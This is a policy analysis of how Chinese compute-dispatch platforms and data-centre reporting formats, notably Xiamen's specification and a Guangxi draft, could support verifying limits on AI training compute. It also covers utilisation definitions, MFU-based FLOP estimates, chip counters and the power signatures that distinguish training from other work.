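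The entire published output of the three national networks, 16 million card-hours, would come to about 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP if every card matched an H100 and averaged 40% of its peak speed. That is close to Epoch AI's estimate for the largest single Chinese training run. At full use, 60,000 H100s would deliver as many card-hours in 11 days. CAICT does not say how long the networks took, but the figures suggest that they carried mostly small jobs, or that the connected machines did most of their work for customers outside the networks.

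### Why large pre-training runs have little need of dispatch

Pre-training is the first and usually the longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large general dataset. A national dispatch system is poorly suited to it. Purple Mountain Laboratories describe the jobs that suit dispatch as temporary and irregular, starting in one place today and another tomorrow. A large pre-training run, by contrast, stays on the same chips for weeks, and the developer can arrange it once, by contract.

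The chips also need to be close together. After each step, they combine their corrections to the model's weights, and a slow link delays them all. The eight national hubs can now reach one another within about 20 milliseconds, according to the news site 环球网 (Huanqiu). That is fast enough for most online services but thousands of times slower than the connections inside a cluster. CAICT says that training across several data centres is technically complex and expensive, and that projects in China were still short-distance trials at the end of 2025.

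The documented cases fit this account. In December 2024, China Telecom said that a single cluster of 10,000 Chinese-made chips had supported the training of its Xingchen model, which has around a trillion parameters (Tianyi Cloud, 2024). Within that cluster, Xirang supplied the training software and restarted the job after faults, which cut recovery time from hours to minutes. China Telecom presumably has good records of the run, but it developed and owned the model and operated Xirang, so an inspector who relied on Xirang's logs would be relying on the company under inspection.

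Engineers elsewhere have also concentrated on one site. *云化的智算中心万卡集群创新与实践* describes a cluster of 18,432 neural processing units, a type of AI chip, with a network that keeps tenants separate. Tests showed it could train models with hundreds of billions of parameters, and the engineers expected it to handle trillions later. A government list of research challenges, *算力强基揭榜行动任务榜单*, sets a similar goal for 2026 of a platform that can train stably on 10,000 chips for at least 30 days. On H100-class chips running at 40% of peak, such a run would use about 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold.

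Chinese media present much smaller users as the beneficiaries of shared computing. Huanqiu reported on a weather forecasting firm in Beijing and a laboratory in Zhengzhou that designs antibody drugs with models of around ten billion parameters. Both use the national supercomputing internet, which gives researchers and companies access to supercomputers. Xirang also offers university teams a research assistant with ready-made software for fluid dynamics and materials chemistry.

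Dispatch could still matter for a limit on cumulative training compute. Fine-tuning jobs are shorter and smaller than pre-training, and a developer could send them wherever chips are free. California's total includes fine-tuning. A scheduling platform might therefore have good records of the last few per cent of a model's training compute but none of the pre-training, which accounts for most of it.

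Owners of large clusters can also keep jobs off the national platforms after joining them. Under Purple Mountain Laboratories' design, an owner with its own scheduling system can place a job on its own machines without asking the central platform, and requests outside capacity only when it runs short. The owner would still report how much capacity is free, so the central platform would show that the chips were busy but have no record of the job.

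### Mixed chips and software

Differences between chips also limit how widely a platform can dispatch a job. Developers program Nvidia's chips with software called CUDA and Huawei's Ascend chips with software called CANN. Common frameworks such as PyTorch hide some of the differences, but a large training program usually contains code tuned for one system, which engineers have to rewrite and test before it runs well on the other.

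Tom's Hardware's *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus data center compute power*, which relays a Reuters report, describes this split as a major obstacle to a single national cloud service. It suggests that MIIT may have to let customers choose their hardware, which would help fill Nvidia clusters but might do little for Huawei clusters. Tianyi Cloud already works this way. Its form for training jobs offers ready-made images for PyTorch and for MindSpore, Huawei's framework.

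Beijing's draft standard is also cautious. It requires new AI computing centres to describe all their hardware in a uniform way and to provide an interface for scheduling across the national hubs, but it only recommends scheduling that mixes chips from different manufacturers. The government's list of research challenges describes a system for dispatching jobs across regions and chip types as something companies have yet to develop. Purple Mountain Laboratories describe a design for training one model on different makes of chip at several sites, but give no measurements. In April 2026, CAICT's *智能算力服务研究报告（2026年）* still named mixed hardware, network bottlenecks and poor matching of supply with demand as constraints on the industry.

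The split helps an inspector in two ways. Customers have to say which chip they want, so a broker's or scheduler's records should contain the chip model, which an inspector needs to convert hours of use into FLOP. The split also narrows the search, because training in one place takes thousands of compatible chips, and few sites in China have them. An inspector could start with a list of those sites and ask each owner what its chips had been used for, whether or not any job had passed through a national platform.

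## What a data centre reports about tenants, jobs and chips

An inspector who questions the owner of a large cluster would want to compare the answers with what the owner's staff had already reported to officials. How much that comparison reveals depends on which data the staff had to report. Xiamen, a city in Fujian province outside the eight national hubs, has published a technical specification, *厦门市算力调度服务平台统一接口文档* (2025), which sets the format of the messages that computing centres send to the city's scheduling platform. Other places collect different data, so the specification is one example of the data a Chinese platform can collect, not a national rule.

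### Two kinds of message

Each day, a centre sends a report on its hardware, its customers and their use of the machines. A separate message covers rental contracts. The main records are:

| Record | One entry for each | Main fields |
|---|---|---|
| Server | GPU server | Identifier, resource pool, processors, memory |
| Card | AI card | Identifier, server, maker, model, rated speed |
| Tenant | Company or institution | Name, social credit code, industry |
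| Daily use | Tenant and day | Total P, Chinese-made P, Nvidia P |
| Trading | Centre | P sold, P unsold, number of customers, new customers this month |
| "Real-time" status | Centre | Rates for GPUs, CPUs, memory and storage |
| Hourly use | Tenant and hour | Rates for GPUs, video memory, CPUs, main memory, storage and network |
| Contract | Rental agreement | Tenant, dates, price, application scenario, description, attached files |

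The specification is version 1.0, and parts of it look unfinished. One example message uses codes missing from the list of indicators. The sample program uses names such as "Baidu resource pool one", so the search company Baidu may have been an expected supplier.

Every message must also carry a label for the type of resource pool, and the only permitted value is "public". A company that keeps a cluster entirely for its own work has no obvious value to enter.

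### The card register

A card is the circuit board that carries an AI chip. Each card has its own entry, which lists its identifier, server, maker, model and rated speed in T (10^12 operations per second, a thousandth of a P). An official can use these entries to count the cards in a centre, sort them by model and see which ones share a server or a pool. MIIT's compute identifiers do not allow such a count.

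If centres resend the full list with each daily report, as the format suggests, an official could also compare one day's list with the next to see which cards had been added or removed. The register would not show why, because it has no field for whether a card is working, broken or sold.

The card's identifier does not have to be the manufacturer's serial number, and the sample identifiers look like database-generated keys. An inspector would need the serial number to match an entry with a sales record or the card in the rack. Shavit's plan to track chips from the factory depends on such matches. The register also leaves out the national compute identifier, so nobody could link Xiamen's cards directly to the national catalogue.

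The reported rated speed is not very reliable, because the specification does not set the numerical precision at which speed is rated, and the centre enters the top of any range the maker quotes. The specification's examples list Huawei's Atlas 300I Duo card at both 280 T and 200 T. These are only sample values, but the format does not tie a model to a fixed speed. An inspector would do better to take the model from the register and look up its speed in the maker's data sheet.

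The form doesn't cover the links between servers, although large training runs depend on those links. A pool of 1,000 cards would have the same entries whether it was a single fast cluster or a collection of separate machines.

### Who rented what

Each tenant's entry lists its name, industry and unified social credit code, an 18-character identifier that every registered company and institution in China has. The code is probably the most useful field in the specification for enforcing a cumulative limit. A tenant has the same code at every data centre, so officials could add up its rentals across many sites, and across cities if other platforms collect the code too.

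But the code identifies a legal entity, so a developer that rents through three subsidiaries appears as three tenants, and someone has to consult company registers to connect them. A reseller appears under its own code, and the specification has no field for the reseller's customer.

The industry field is a single letter from a national classification with 20 categories. An AI developer would probably fall under I (telecoms, software and IT services) or M (scientific research and technical services), neither of which is specific to AI.

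The daily "user usage" record lists how much computing power each tenant has leased, in P, with separate amounts for Chinese-made and Nvidia chips. The amounts include leased chips that did no work that day. One sample company has 100 P, with 60 P from Chinese-made chips and 40 P from Nvidia chips. The record has no column for chips from AMD or any other foreign maker.

The split helps an inspector because useful work per P depends on the type of chip, but the record does not give the number of chips. If the 60 P consisted of cards rated at 280 T, the company would have about 214 of them, but the number would differ for another model. The card entries are not linked to the tenant entries, so an official would know which cards the centre owns and how much each tenant leases, but could match tenants to cards only in simple cases, such as a centre with a single model of card.

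Some of the totals can be checked against each other. The rated speeds of all the cards should add up to the P sold plus the P unsold, and the tenants' daily figures should add up to the P sold. These checks would catch careless reporting but not a careful false report, because the same centre supplies every number.

The specification describes tenants as organisations that lease computing power, and it does not specify how owners should report their own use. An owner that trains a model on its own machines might list itself as a customer, leave the capacity in the unsold P or take the cards out of the register.

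### The hourly readings

Every day, the centre sends 24 hourly entries for each tenant. Each entry has six percentages, including the use of GPUs (AI chips), video memory (the memory on the card that holds the model while it runs) and network bandwidth. A 90-day training run would leave 2,160 GPU readings under the tenant's name. From these readings, an inspector can tell whether a tenant used its chips or left them idle, which the daily figure for leased P doesn't show.

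The specification gives no formula for the percentages. A centre could report the average over the hour or a single reading taken on the hour, and it could average over all the tenant's cards or only those that were switched on. Even if every centre averaged over all cards, it would report 50% both for a tenant that ran 500 cards at full load and left another 500 idle and for a tenant whose 1,000 cards were each busy half the time. If a tenant has both Huawei and Nvidia cards, the centre reports one figure covering both.

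The single figure for network use also combines traffic between servers with traffic to outside users. Training loads the links between servers heavily, while a chatbot service sends more of its traffic to users.

### Contracts and the missing code for training

The contract report gives the contract number, the tenant's name and credit code, the price, the dates of signing, start and end, an application scenario and a free-text description. The centre must attach at least one file with the contract number in its name, presumably the signed contract. The report has no field for how much computing power the contract covers. To find the number of P or cards, an official would have to open the file or compare the contract's dates with the daily records.

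The application scenario comes from a table of 13 codes: smart transport, manufacturing, healthcare, government services, finance, education, culture and tourism, cities, commerce, supply chains, agriculture, marine industries and business parks. There is no code for model training, for inference (running a finished model for its users) or for "other". A hospital training its own diagnostic model and one renting chips to run a model it had bought would both be code 2. A company training a general-purpose model would have to pick a sector that does not fit, and the word "training" could appear only in the free-text description or the attached file.

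In 2024 Xiamen's city government set up a subsidy for AI computing, worth up to 50 million yuan a year across the city, to cut companies' costs of developing, training and applying large models. Under *厦门市人民政府办公厅关于加快推进智能算力发展和应用的通知* (2024), a company that spends at least 50,000 yuan a year on qualifying services can claim back up to half. The government pays part of the bill, which may be why centres have to upload the contracts. Officials would not need a code to separate training from application, since the subsidy covers both.

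### What no field records

No field in Xiamen's specification identifies a job. The records are broken down by centre, tenant and hour, so an official cannot see whether a tenant ran one program or a thousand in a given hour. The records also lack the number of chips per job, the start and stop times of a run, and the job type. An inspector could estimate how much computation a tenant might have done over 90 days, but could not tell whether all of it went into one model.

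The form also has no field for electricity or for the number of operations the chips performed. Anyone who wants a FLOP total has to estimate it from the leased capacity, the hours and the hourly GPU rate.

### One word for three measurements

Chinese documents use words that translate as "utilisation" for at least three different measurements. The table applies them to an imaginary data centre with 80 of its 100 racks in use. Its AI chips have a total capacity of 100 P, of which customers lease 50 P. The leased chips are recorded as busy 60% of the time.

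| Measurement | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rack occupancy (上架率) | Racks in use divided by racks installed | 80% |
| Allocation rate (已分配率) | P leased divided by total P | 50% |
| Device utilisation (GPU利用率) | Share of time in which a chip reports that it is busy | 60% |

All three figures are accurate, but an official who saw only the "utilisation" column of a report could conclude that the centre was nearly full or half empty, depending on which one it showed. If the unleased chips were idle, the centre's chips as a whole were busy 30% of the time, which none of the three measurements shows. MFU is usually lower than device utilisation.

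Rack occupancy is the oldest and coarsest of the three. An annex on the Beijing municipal government's website defines "data-centre utilisation" (数据中心利用率) as rack occupancy. That measure suits a business that rents out rack space, but it is almost useless to an inspector because a rack full of storage servers counts the same as a rack full of AI chips.

Xiamen's specification contains two of the measurements under similar names. Its "real-time status" record includes the GPU usage rate (使用率) of the whole centre, which a note defines as the allocation rate. If a pool has 100 P and customers lease 50 P, the centre reports 50%, even if every leased chip is idle. The hourly tenant records use a different word, 利用率, and appear to measure how busy the chips are. Beijing uses the same word for racks.

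A national figure that mixed these measurements would be useless for checking a limit on training runs. One city might report leased capacity and another chip activity, and a national platform might average the two. A large training run would then raise the first city's figure only when the tenant signed the lease, but would raise the second city's figure throughout the run.

### The Guangxi draft

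A proposed standard from Guangxi, a region in southern China, would fill several of the gaps in Xiamen's form. *算力监控平台建设技术规范* (2026) is a working draft that an e-commerce trade federation would issue. It lists what a computing monitoring platform should collect from data centres, public clouds and supercomputers, including each job's type, priority and duration, scheduling records, job queue length and network state. The platform should sample core measurements, such as GPU load, at least once a minute and ordinary ones at least every five minutes.

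| What an inspector wants | Xiamen specification | Guangxi draft |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant's identity | Name and social credit code | Not in the list of data to collect |
| Job type | None, only a sector code on the contract | Yes, but no list of types |
| Job duration | None | Yes |
| Chips per job | None | None, unless the scheduling records show it |
| Chip activity | Hourly, for each tenant | At least once a minute |
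| Electricity | None | Yes, for computing equipment and rooms |
| Operations performed | None | "Computing output", with no definition |
| How long to keep data | No rule | At least three months for real-time data, one year for historical data |

Xiamen's records are better than Guangxi's would be for finding out who rented the chips, but worse for finding out what the chips did. An inspector needs both facts in one record, since a list of long jobs without names does not show which company is close to a limit. The Guangxi draft does not make tenants' names part of the monitoring data, though the platform may hold them, since the draft treats user information as sensitive data that the platform should encrypt and partly hide.

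The draft's collection methods would probably also give the least detail about the machines that matter most for a limit. On equipment that the platform's operator owns, the draft allows software agents, which give finer and faster readings. For other companies' equipment, and for machines that run critical work, it gives preference to non-intrusive methods, such as requesting data through an interface or analysing network traffic. A frontier developer's cluster would fall into both of these categories.

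The minimum storage periods are short for checking a cumulative limit. Real-time data must be kept for at least three months, which would just cover a 90-day run if the inspector arrived on the day it ended. If the inspector arrived a month later, the first month of minute-by-minute readings might be gone. Historical data must be kept for at least a year, but the draft does not specify how detailed they must be.

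The draft is rough. The English title on its cover, "Clinical Auxiliary Examination Management Specifications", seems to be left over from a medical document. The spaces for the organisations and people who drafted it are blank, and the section on acceptance tests refers to the wrong chapters. It may change a great deal before it is published, if it is published at all.

The draft cites both MIIT's 2026 notice on automated monitoring and technical documents from the planning commission's side of the network. A local platform that followed the draft would be meant to serve both national systems.

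### The national committee's documents

The technical documents on the planning commission's side come from the National Data Standardisation Technical Committee (TC609). China's standards authority approved the committee in October 2024, and the National Data Administration guides its work. By November 2025 the committee had published nine documents on the integrated computing network, according to a report by SESEC (2025), a European project that follows standard-setting in China. They cover subjects including connecting computing resources, measuring computing power and efficiency, management and scheduling, billing, and security. The billing document could matter to an inspector because a provider that charges by use has to record how much each customer used.

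The document closest to Xiamen's specification would be one on the monitoring interface, the format in which platforms pass data to the national level. TC609 sought public comment on seven draft documents from 7 June to 6 July 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's *National Data Standardisation Technical Committee closes consultation on seven technical documents* (2025) lists monitoring interfaces among them. The other six subjects, including billing, resource management and the capabilities of computing centres, all seem to match titles among the nine documents published by November, but the monitoring interface does not.

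It came back in another form two months later, in January 2026, when the committee's programme gained 12 national standard projects for the network. They include "Interface Requirements for Computing Power Monitoring" and a set of guidelines for the monitoring and scheduling platform, according to SESEC's *China's National Integrated Computing Network Framework Takes Shape with Draft Standards* (2026). In April, committee members and industry representatives reviewed drafts of two of the other standards, on pooling AI computing resources and on network connections. All three state telecom operators took part, and China Mobile's research institute was one of the two organisations leading the drafting. Companies that will have to report data are therefore helping to write some of the network's standards.

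The monitoring interface standard will matter more for a limit on training than any city's specification, because it could determine whether the local platform passes on a tenant's credit code or a job's duration. A city may collect 144 readings a day for each tenant (six percentages an hour) but send the national platform only one average for each data centre.

MIIT is preparing its own standards in parallel. Its October 2025 draft guide called for more than 50 new or revised standards by 2027, including some on computing platforms and interconnection, according to LexisNexis' *MIIT Seeks Comments on Guide for the Development of a System* (2025). The two sets may be compatible, but a data centre that reports to both sides could have to fill in two lists of fields and apply two definitions of "utilisation".

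### Which of these documents are binding

None of the detailed documents requires every data centre in China to report its tenants and jobs. Xiamen's specification marks many fields as required, but that only means a centre must fill them in for the platform to accept its message. The specification does not legally oblige centres to connect, and it sets no penalty for those that don't. The Guangxi draft is not binding, and even after publication it would be a group standard, which Chinese associations issue for voluntary use, like Sichuan's scheduling standard of October 2025.

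TC609's published technical documents rank below national standards. The 12 projects of January 2026 would become national documents, but each has a Z in its project number, which marks a guidance document, whereas projects for mandatory national standards have a Q. SESEC nonetheless advises European firms that compliance is becoming a prerequisite for selling into the Chinese market. Even without legal force, the standards could become a prerequisite if ministries cite them in notices or local governments make them a condition of contracts and subsidies.

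If MIIT's January 2026 notice on automated monitoring leads to a general duty to report, the reports' value to an inspector will depend on which fields they must include.

Most large data centres already have reporting duties, but these cover much less than Xiamen's. The Shanghai commission's notice on the national census of March 2025 covers rack occupancy, the number of chips, the share made in China, investment, design energy efficiency and the share of green electricity, but not tenants or jobs. An inspector with the census forms would know roughly how many chips a company had on the night of 31 March 2025, but would have to ask the company what it did with them.

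## From usage data to an estimate of training compute

The leased P, the hours and the hourly GPU utilization rate in Xiamen's records are enough for a quick estimate of a tenant's FLOP. The estimate is usually several times too high, because a chip may do little arithmetic while it is recorded as busy.

### A worked example

Suppose a tenant leases 5,000 P, equal to about 5,050 Nvidia H100s, and the data centre reports a GPU rate of 85% for every hour. The example message in Xiamen's specification also uses 85%. According to *智能算力云平台评估规范* (2025), a Shanghai industry standard for testing AI cloud platforms, a platform under a varied load should keep its use of resources between 70% and 85%.

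1. Convert the capacity to a speed: 5,000 × 10^15 = 5 × 10^18 FLOP per second.
2. Multiply by the 86,400 seconds in a day: 4.32 × 10^23 FLOP, the most the chips could do at peak.
3. Multiply by 0.85: about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP a day.
4. Divide 10^25 by the daily figure: 27 days.

Step 3 uses the GPU rate as if it were MFU. If the tenant's MFU is 30%, step 3 becomes 4.32 × 10^23 × 0.30, or about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP a day, and the tenant needs 77 days. The 30% replaces the 85% rather than being multiplied by it, because MFU already accounts for idle time.

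The table repeats the calculation for a limit of 10^26 FLOP and adds two MFU values, 56% and 18%, that developers have published for real training.

| Share of peak speed | FLOP a day | Days to 10^25 | Days to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (ceiling) | 4.3 × 10^23 | 23 | 231 |
| 85% (the GPU rate) | 3.7 × 10^23 | 27 | 272 |
| 56% | 2.4 × 10^23 | 41 | 413 |
| 30% | 1.3 × 10^23 | 77 | 772 |
| 18% | 0.8 × 10^23 | 129 | 1,286 |

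To finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, a developer would need about 15,000 P if its chips averaged 85% of peak performance, but about 43,000 P if they averaged 30%. An official who mistook an 85% GPU utilization rate for the share of peak performance, when the true share was 30%, would therefore look for clusters only about a third as large as the run needs.

### How a busy chip can do little arithmetic

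Huawei Cloud's *GPU Metrics*, a guide to the readings its customers can collect from Nvidia chips, defines GPU utilisation as the time in which at least one kernel is active. A kernel is a piece of a program that runs on the chip. The reading does not depend on how much of the chip the kernel uses, so a kernel that occupies one of an H100's 132 processing blocks for a whole second gives a reading of 100%.

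The type of circuit a program uses matters too. Nearly all of an H100's rated speed comes from its tensor cores, which only multiply matrices. According to *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, a paper by Nvidia engineers (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026), one block can perform 4,096 16-bit operations per clock cycle on its tensor cores but only 256 32-bit operations on its ordinary circuits. A program that did not use the tensor cores could keep the chip busy all day at about 6% of its rated speed.

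Training programs do use the tensor cores, but they lose much of the cores' speed to waiting. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) estimates that exchanging data between 64 chips adds 10–15% overhead in one common method. If engineers also split the model into four stages that run one after another, stages are idle for 15–25% of the time. When memory is the bottleneck, GPU utilisation can stay high while MFU drops, according to *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026).

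A third measure, hardware FLOP utilisation (HFU), usually falls between device utilisation and MFU. Like MFU, it is a share of peak speed, but it counts every operation the chip performed, needed or not. The two differ mainly because developers save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them later. A normal training step takes three units of work, one for the forward pass through the model and two for the backward pass, which calculates corrections to the model. Full recalculation adds a fourth unit, making HFU a third higher than MFU.

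Pedersen and colleagues found such a case in a model trained on 256 chips. The training software reported an MFU of 26%, while the chips' counters showed 34%. When the engineers included the repeated work in the software's count, the MFU rose to 33%. This run's total would therefore be higher under a legal limit that counted every operation than under one that counted only the necessary ones.

The Shanghai standard lists HFU and MFU among its abbreviations and calls for tests of both, but it gives no formula for either. Alibaba Cloud and several Chinese chipmakers helped draft it, so the companies that would have to supply these figures already know the measures. Xiamen's form includes neither measure.

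A data centre usually could not calculate a tenant's MFU anyway. MFU is the number of tokens (pieces of text) the program processes per second, multiplied by the FLOP needed per token and divided by the chips' peak speed. The FLOP per token is roughly six times the number of parameters the model uses for that token, plus a term that grows with the length of the text. For a model with eight billion parameters, *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) gives about 58 billion FLOP per token. Normally only the tenant knows the token rate, parameter count and text length.

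### Measured MFU in large runs

Developers often publish the MFU of their training runs. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) gives it for a very large model that Huawei trained on its own Ascend chips. *EngGPT2* (2026) and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) give it for language models trained on Nvidia chips, and *Deep Ignorance* (2025) gives it for a smaller project on the effects of filtering training data. Pedersen and colleagues measured 608 jobs that one research group ran over two weeks in 2025.

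| Source | Chips | MFU |
|---|---|---|
| *Deep Ignorance* | 128 Nvidia H100s | 56% |
| *Pangu Ultra MoE* | About 6,000 Huawei Ascend chips | 30% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, all jobs | 8 to 5,888 Nvidia H100s | 25% on average |
| *EngGPT2*, pre-training | Nvidia A100s | 21% on average, 31% at best |
| *Beam Model Technical Report*, pre-training | Nvidia B300s | 21% in steady running, 18% including slow restarts |
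| Pedersen and colleagues, largest jobs | 5,888 Nvidia H100s | 14% |

The highest value comes from the smallest cluster, where chips spend the least time waiting. But size alone is a poor guide. Pedersen and colleagues found that jobs on 1,024 chips averaged 35%, while jobs on 1,536 chips averaged 12%. They consider 35–50% healthy, but the fleet of Nvidia clusters they reviewed averaged about 20%. An inspector who assumed 40%, the minimum that *The Hitchhiker's Guide* recommends, would probably overestimate the compute used in most of these runs.

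MFU also changes during a model's development. EngGPT2's developers recorded 21% in pre-training, 14% while training on longer texts and 8% in a later stage that processed its data differently. The 8% value hardly affected the total of 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP, because that stage used only about 12,000 chip-hours, compared with about 235,000 for pre-training.

Software tuning can raise MFU without any change to the hardware or the lease. *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025) reports a 35% relative gain on Ascend chips, enough to lift a cluster from 22% to 30%. Two tenants with the same chips and GPU rate could therefore have identical records even if one did a third more training.

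Huawei's 30% is the only value in the table for Ascend chips, and Huawei had good reason to publish a favourable result. Assuming 30% is reasonable for a well-tuned Chinese run, but an inspector should, at a minimum, also estimate training compute using 20% and 50%.

### Other errors and their size

The gap between GPU rate and MFU is the largest source of error in the calculation for most training runs. Several other errors can double or halve the result.

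| Source of error | Effect on the estimate | Size |
|---|---|---|
| The centre enters an H100's 8-bit speed | Too high | 2 times |
| The centre enters 280 T for a card with a true speed of 200 T | Too high | 1.4 times |
| The tenant trains with 8-bit numbers on H100s | Too low | Up to 2 times |
| The tenant trains with 4-bit numbers on Nvidia's GB200 | Too low | Up to 4 times |
| Half the tenant's chips are off and the centre leaves them out of the average | Too high | 2 times |
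| One GPU rate covers two types of chip | Either | From half the true value to a third above it, in the example below |
| The centre takes one reading an hour | Either | About 1.5 percentage points over 90 days |

**Rated speed.** Xiamen's form doesn't specify a numerical precision, so a centre could enter an H100's speed as 989 × 10^12 operations per second, the 16-bit figure, or 1,978 × 10^12, the 8-bit one. Even the 16-bit figure is optimistic, since *Deep Ignorance* cites a practical maximum of 794.5 × 10^12, about 80% of the published 16-bit peak.

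**Lower precision.** Errors from lower-precision training are more serious because they can make an estimate too low. A tenant who trains with numbers smaller than 16 bits can exceed the chip's FP16 peak. *Format-Aware Fusion* measures 4-bit training against a chip's 16-bit peak, and by that measure MFU could in principle exceed 100%. Pedersen and colleagues found that in matrix multiplication on the GB200, 8-bit arithmetic ran about 1.8 times as fast as 16-bit, and 4-bit about 3.4 times as fast.

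Real training may gain much less from low-precision arithmetic. The same engineers followed a run on 6,144 GB200s that mixed 4-bit, 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic. Switching the run to 16-bit alone left the number of operations per second roughly the same. But an inspector who wants a safe upper bound still has to allow for the faster low-precision speeds, unless the rule counts a 4-bit operation as a fraction of a 16-bit one.

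If a tenant uses chips of different speeds, average utilization per card can misstate how much of the tenant's computing capacity is busy. Suppose that 3,000 of the tenant's 5,000 P come from Ascend chips and 2,000 P from H100s. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026), a paper on training with Ascend chips, uses a peak of about 353 × 10^12 FLOP per second for each chip. At that speed, the tenant has about 8,500 Ascend chips and 2,000 H100s. If all the Ascend chips are busy and all the H100s are idle, the average over cards is 81%, although only 60% of the capacity is busy. In the reverse case, the average is 19%, although 40% of the capacity is busy.

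Some records omit the type of chip. The University of Chicago's *Utilization* page for a research cluster reports about 810,000 GPU-hours in the year to date. Users can request a particular GPU model, but the accounting record shows only that a job used a GPU. At peak speed, those hours would come to 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP on H100s or 0.9 × 10^24 on the older A100s.

**Idle capacity.** The Chicago page also warns that the scheduler records whether a GPU was assigned to a job but not whether it was busy. Xiamen's hourly rate can reveal idle chips only if the centre includes them in the average.

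**Hourly readings.** A true average over each hour adds no error to the total. If a centre instead takes a single reading on the hour, chance errors mostly cancel out over the 2,160 readings in 90 days, but would be around 15 percentage points for a single day. Both estimates assume the worst case for chance error, in which all of a tenant's chips are busy or idle together. Errors would not cancel out if a program paused at the same minute every hour.

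### What the record can support

Chips do no arithmetic when no program is running on them, so multiplying the leased capacity by the GPU rate and the time gives an upper bound on the tenant's compute. In the example, the tenant could not have passed 10^25 FLOP before day 27. With 8-bit training on H100s, the earliest possible date is day 14. The bound holds only if the reports are accurate and the average includes every leased chip.

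An inspector could use this to rule out small tenants and concentrate on the rest. At a GPU rate of 85% and 16-bit precision, a tenant with less than about 370 P could not reach 10^25 FLOP in a year, and one with less than about 3,700 P could not reach 10^26. Allowing for 8-bit training halves both thresholds.

For larger tenants, the record gives an inspector reason to ask questions, but it cannot prove a violation. At an MFU of 30%, reaching 10^25 FLOP in a year takes about 1,060 P, so many tenants between 370 P and 1,060 P would be on the inspector's list without having come near the limit.

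The usage record gives no useful lower bound on training compute. *EvoSkillRec* (2026) measured a model FLOP utilization (MFU) of 1.43% for a model that recommends products or videos, running on six Nvidia A800s. A tenant using 5,000 P at that MFU would need more than four years to perform 10^25 FLOP, though its GPU utilization might still be high. The upper bound also doesn't show whether the work was training.

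The size of a single run also can't be determined from the record, because it does not identify jobs. The 10^25 FLOP that the tenant in the example performs over 77 days could be one training run or fifty separate experiments of 2 × 10^23 FLOP each. If a run continued at another data centre, the tenant's total at this one would not be a reliable upper bound on the run's size.

### Chip counters that would narrow the range

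Chips already produce better measurements than the GPU rate. Nvidia's monitoring software, DCGM, can report tensor pipe activity, the share of clock cycles in which the tensor cores are working. Huawei Cloud offers this measurement to customers with Nvidia chips, along with clock speed, power draw and the amount of data moving between chips.

Pedersen and colleagues combined two of these readings:

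estimated utilisation = tensor pipe activity × (current clock speed ÷ maximum clock speed)

The clock speed matters because chips slow down to control heat and power. In one test, an H100 that multiplied large matrices continuously ran at 1,352 MHz on average, compared with the tensor cores' maximum of 1,830 MHz. At that clock speed, its tensor cores would deliver only 74% of their rated speed even if they were active in every cycle.

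If the tenant in the example had a tensor pipe activity of 35% and an average clock of 1,600 MHz, the estimate would be about 31%, or 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP a day. The data centre could calculate this estimate without seeing the tenant's program or knowing anything about the tenant's model.

The method's estimates are close to MFU for large jobs. They differed from MFU by an average of 6.2 percentage points across all 608 jobs, and by less than five points for every group of jobs on 768 chips or more. If an inspector estimated 30%, with an error of five points either way, the tenant would reach 10^25 FLOP between day 66 and day 93. With only published MFU values, the range would be at least as wide as day 41 to day 129.

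The correlation between the two measures was weaker than these averages suggest, at 0.53 for all jobs, where 1 would be a perfect match. It rose to 0.78 after the engineers excluded 82 jobs for which the training software had miscounted FLOP. They had good reason to blame the software. For one 288-chip job, the software reported an MFU of 54%, while the counters indicated 26%. The software had overestimated the size of parts of the model, and correcting its formula cut the MFU to 18%. A developer could therefore accidentally overstate its training compute threefold, so an inspector should not assume the developer's figure is correct when using it to check the counters.

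The counters record recalculated operations as well as necessary ones, so they measure something closer to HFU than to MFU. They also give a share of peak speed without showing which precision the program used, so an inspector would still have to find out whether the 16-bit or the 8-bit peak applies.

Power draw offers a rough cross-check. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* models power as rising linearly with MFU when arithmetic is the bottleneck, as it usually is in production training of language models. The relationship does not hold when memory is the bottleneck. A tenant with a high GPU rate and low power draw is probably doing little arithmetic, but power alone would not give a reliable FLOP total.

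Alibaba's own AI chips, PPUs, supply most of the same readings. According to Alibaba Cloud's *管理监控工具DCGM(v2.1)*, the company adapted the open-source version of Nvidia's software, and its tool supports tensor pipe activity, current and maximum clock speed, and power draw. It can also read each chip's serial number, which Xiamen's card register does not require. The formula should therefore be calculable for PPUs, but its accuracy there would need testing because Pedersen and colleagues tested only Nvidia chips.

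The tensor counter averages over at most 30 seconds, so Pedersen and colleagues recommend reading it at least that often. The data centre could then send the platform a single daily average for each tenant, fewer numbers than Xiamen collects now. On Alibaba's chips, the detailed readings use hardware that engineers also need for their performance tools. The engineers can pause the readings, and the record then shows "N/A" for that period.

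The evidence is weakest for Huawei's Ascend chips. *HyperParallel-FSDP* takes its MFU values from the training software's logs, which the tenant holds, and derives even the peak speed of 353 × 10^12 from those logs. Until engineers publish a test of Ascend's own counters against MFU, an inspector of an Ascend cluster would have to rely on the tenant's logs or use the upper bound.

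## Telling training from other work

Xiamen's records do not show whether a tenant was training a model, so an inspector would have to work it out from how the machines behaved.

### How a large training run behaves

In most large training runs, the chips work in lockstep because they have to exchange corrections after every step, so the cluster's power draw rises and falls with each step. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes steps of about a second, with power falling by roughly 30% during the exchange. *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on smoothing these swings, says large clusters may shed 80–95% of their load in a fraction of a second. The size of the drop probably depends on the hardware and on how engineers arrange the exchange.

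Saving checkpoints, which are copies of the model that let training resume after a fault, adds a slower pattern to power use. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025) reports that measured chip power during pre-training stayed steady while the model trained and dropped quickly during each save.

Unlike a training run's, a chatbot service's power draw fluctuates irregularly from moment to moment, because requests arrive at random and the server adds them to its batch and removes them at every step. Its load should also vary with the time of day, since a service with mostly Chinese users will have few of them online at four in the morning.

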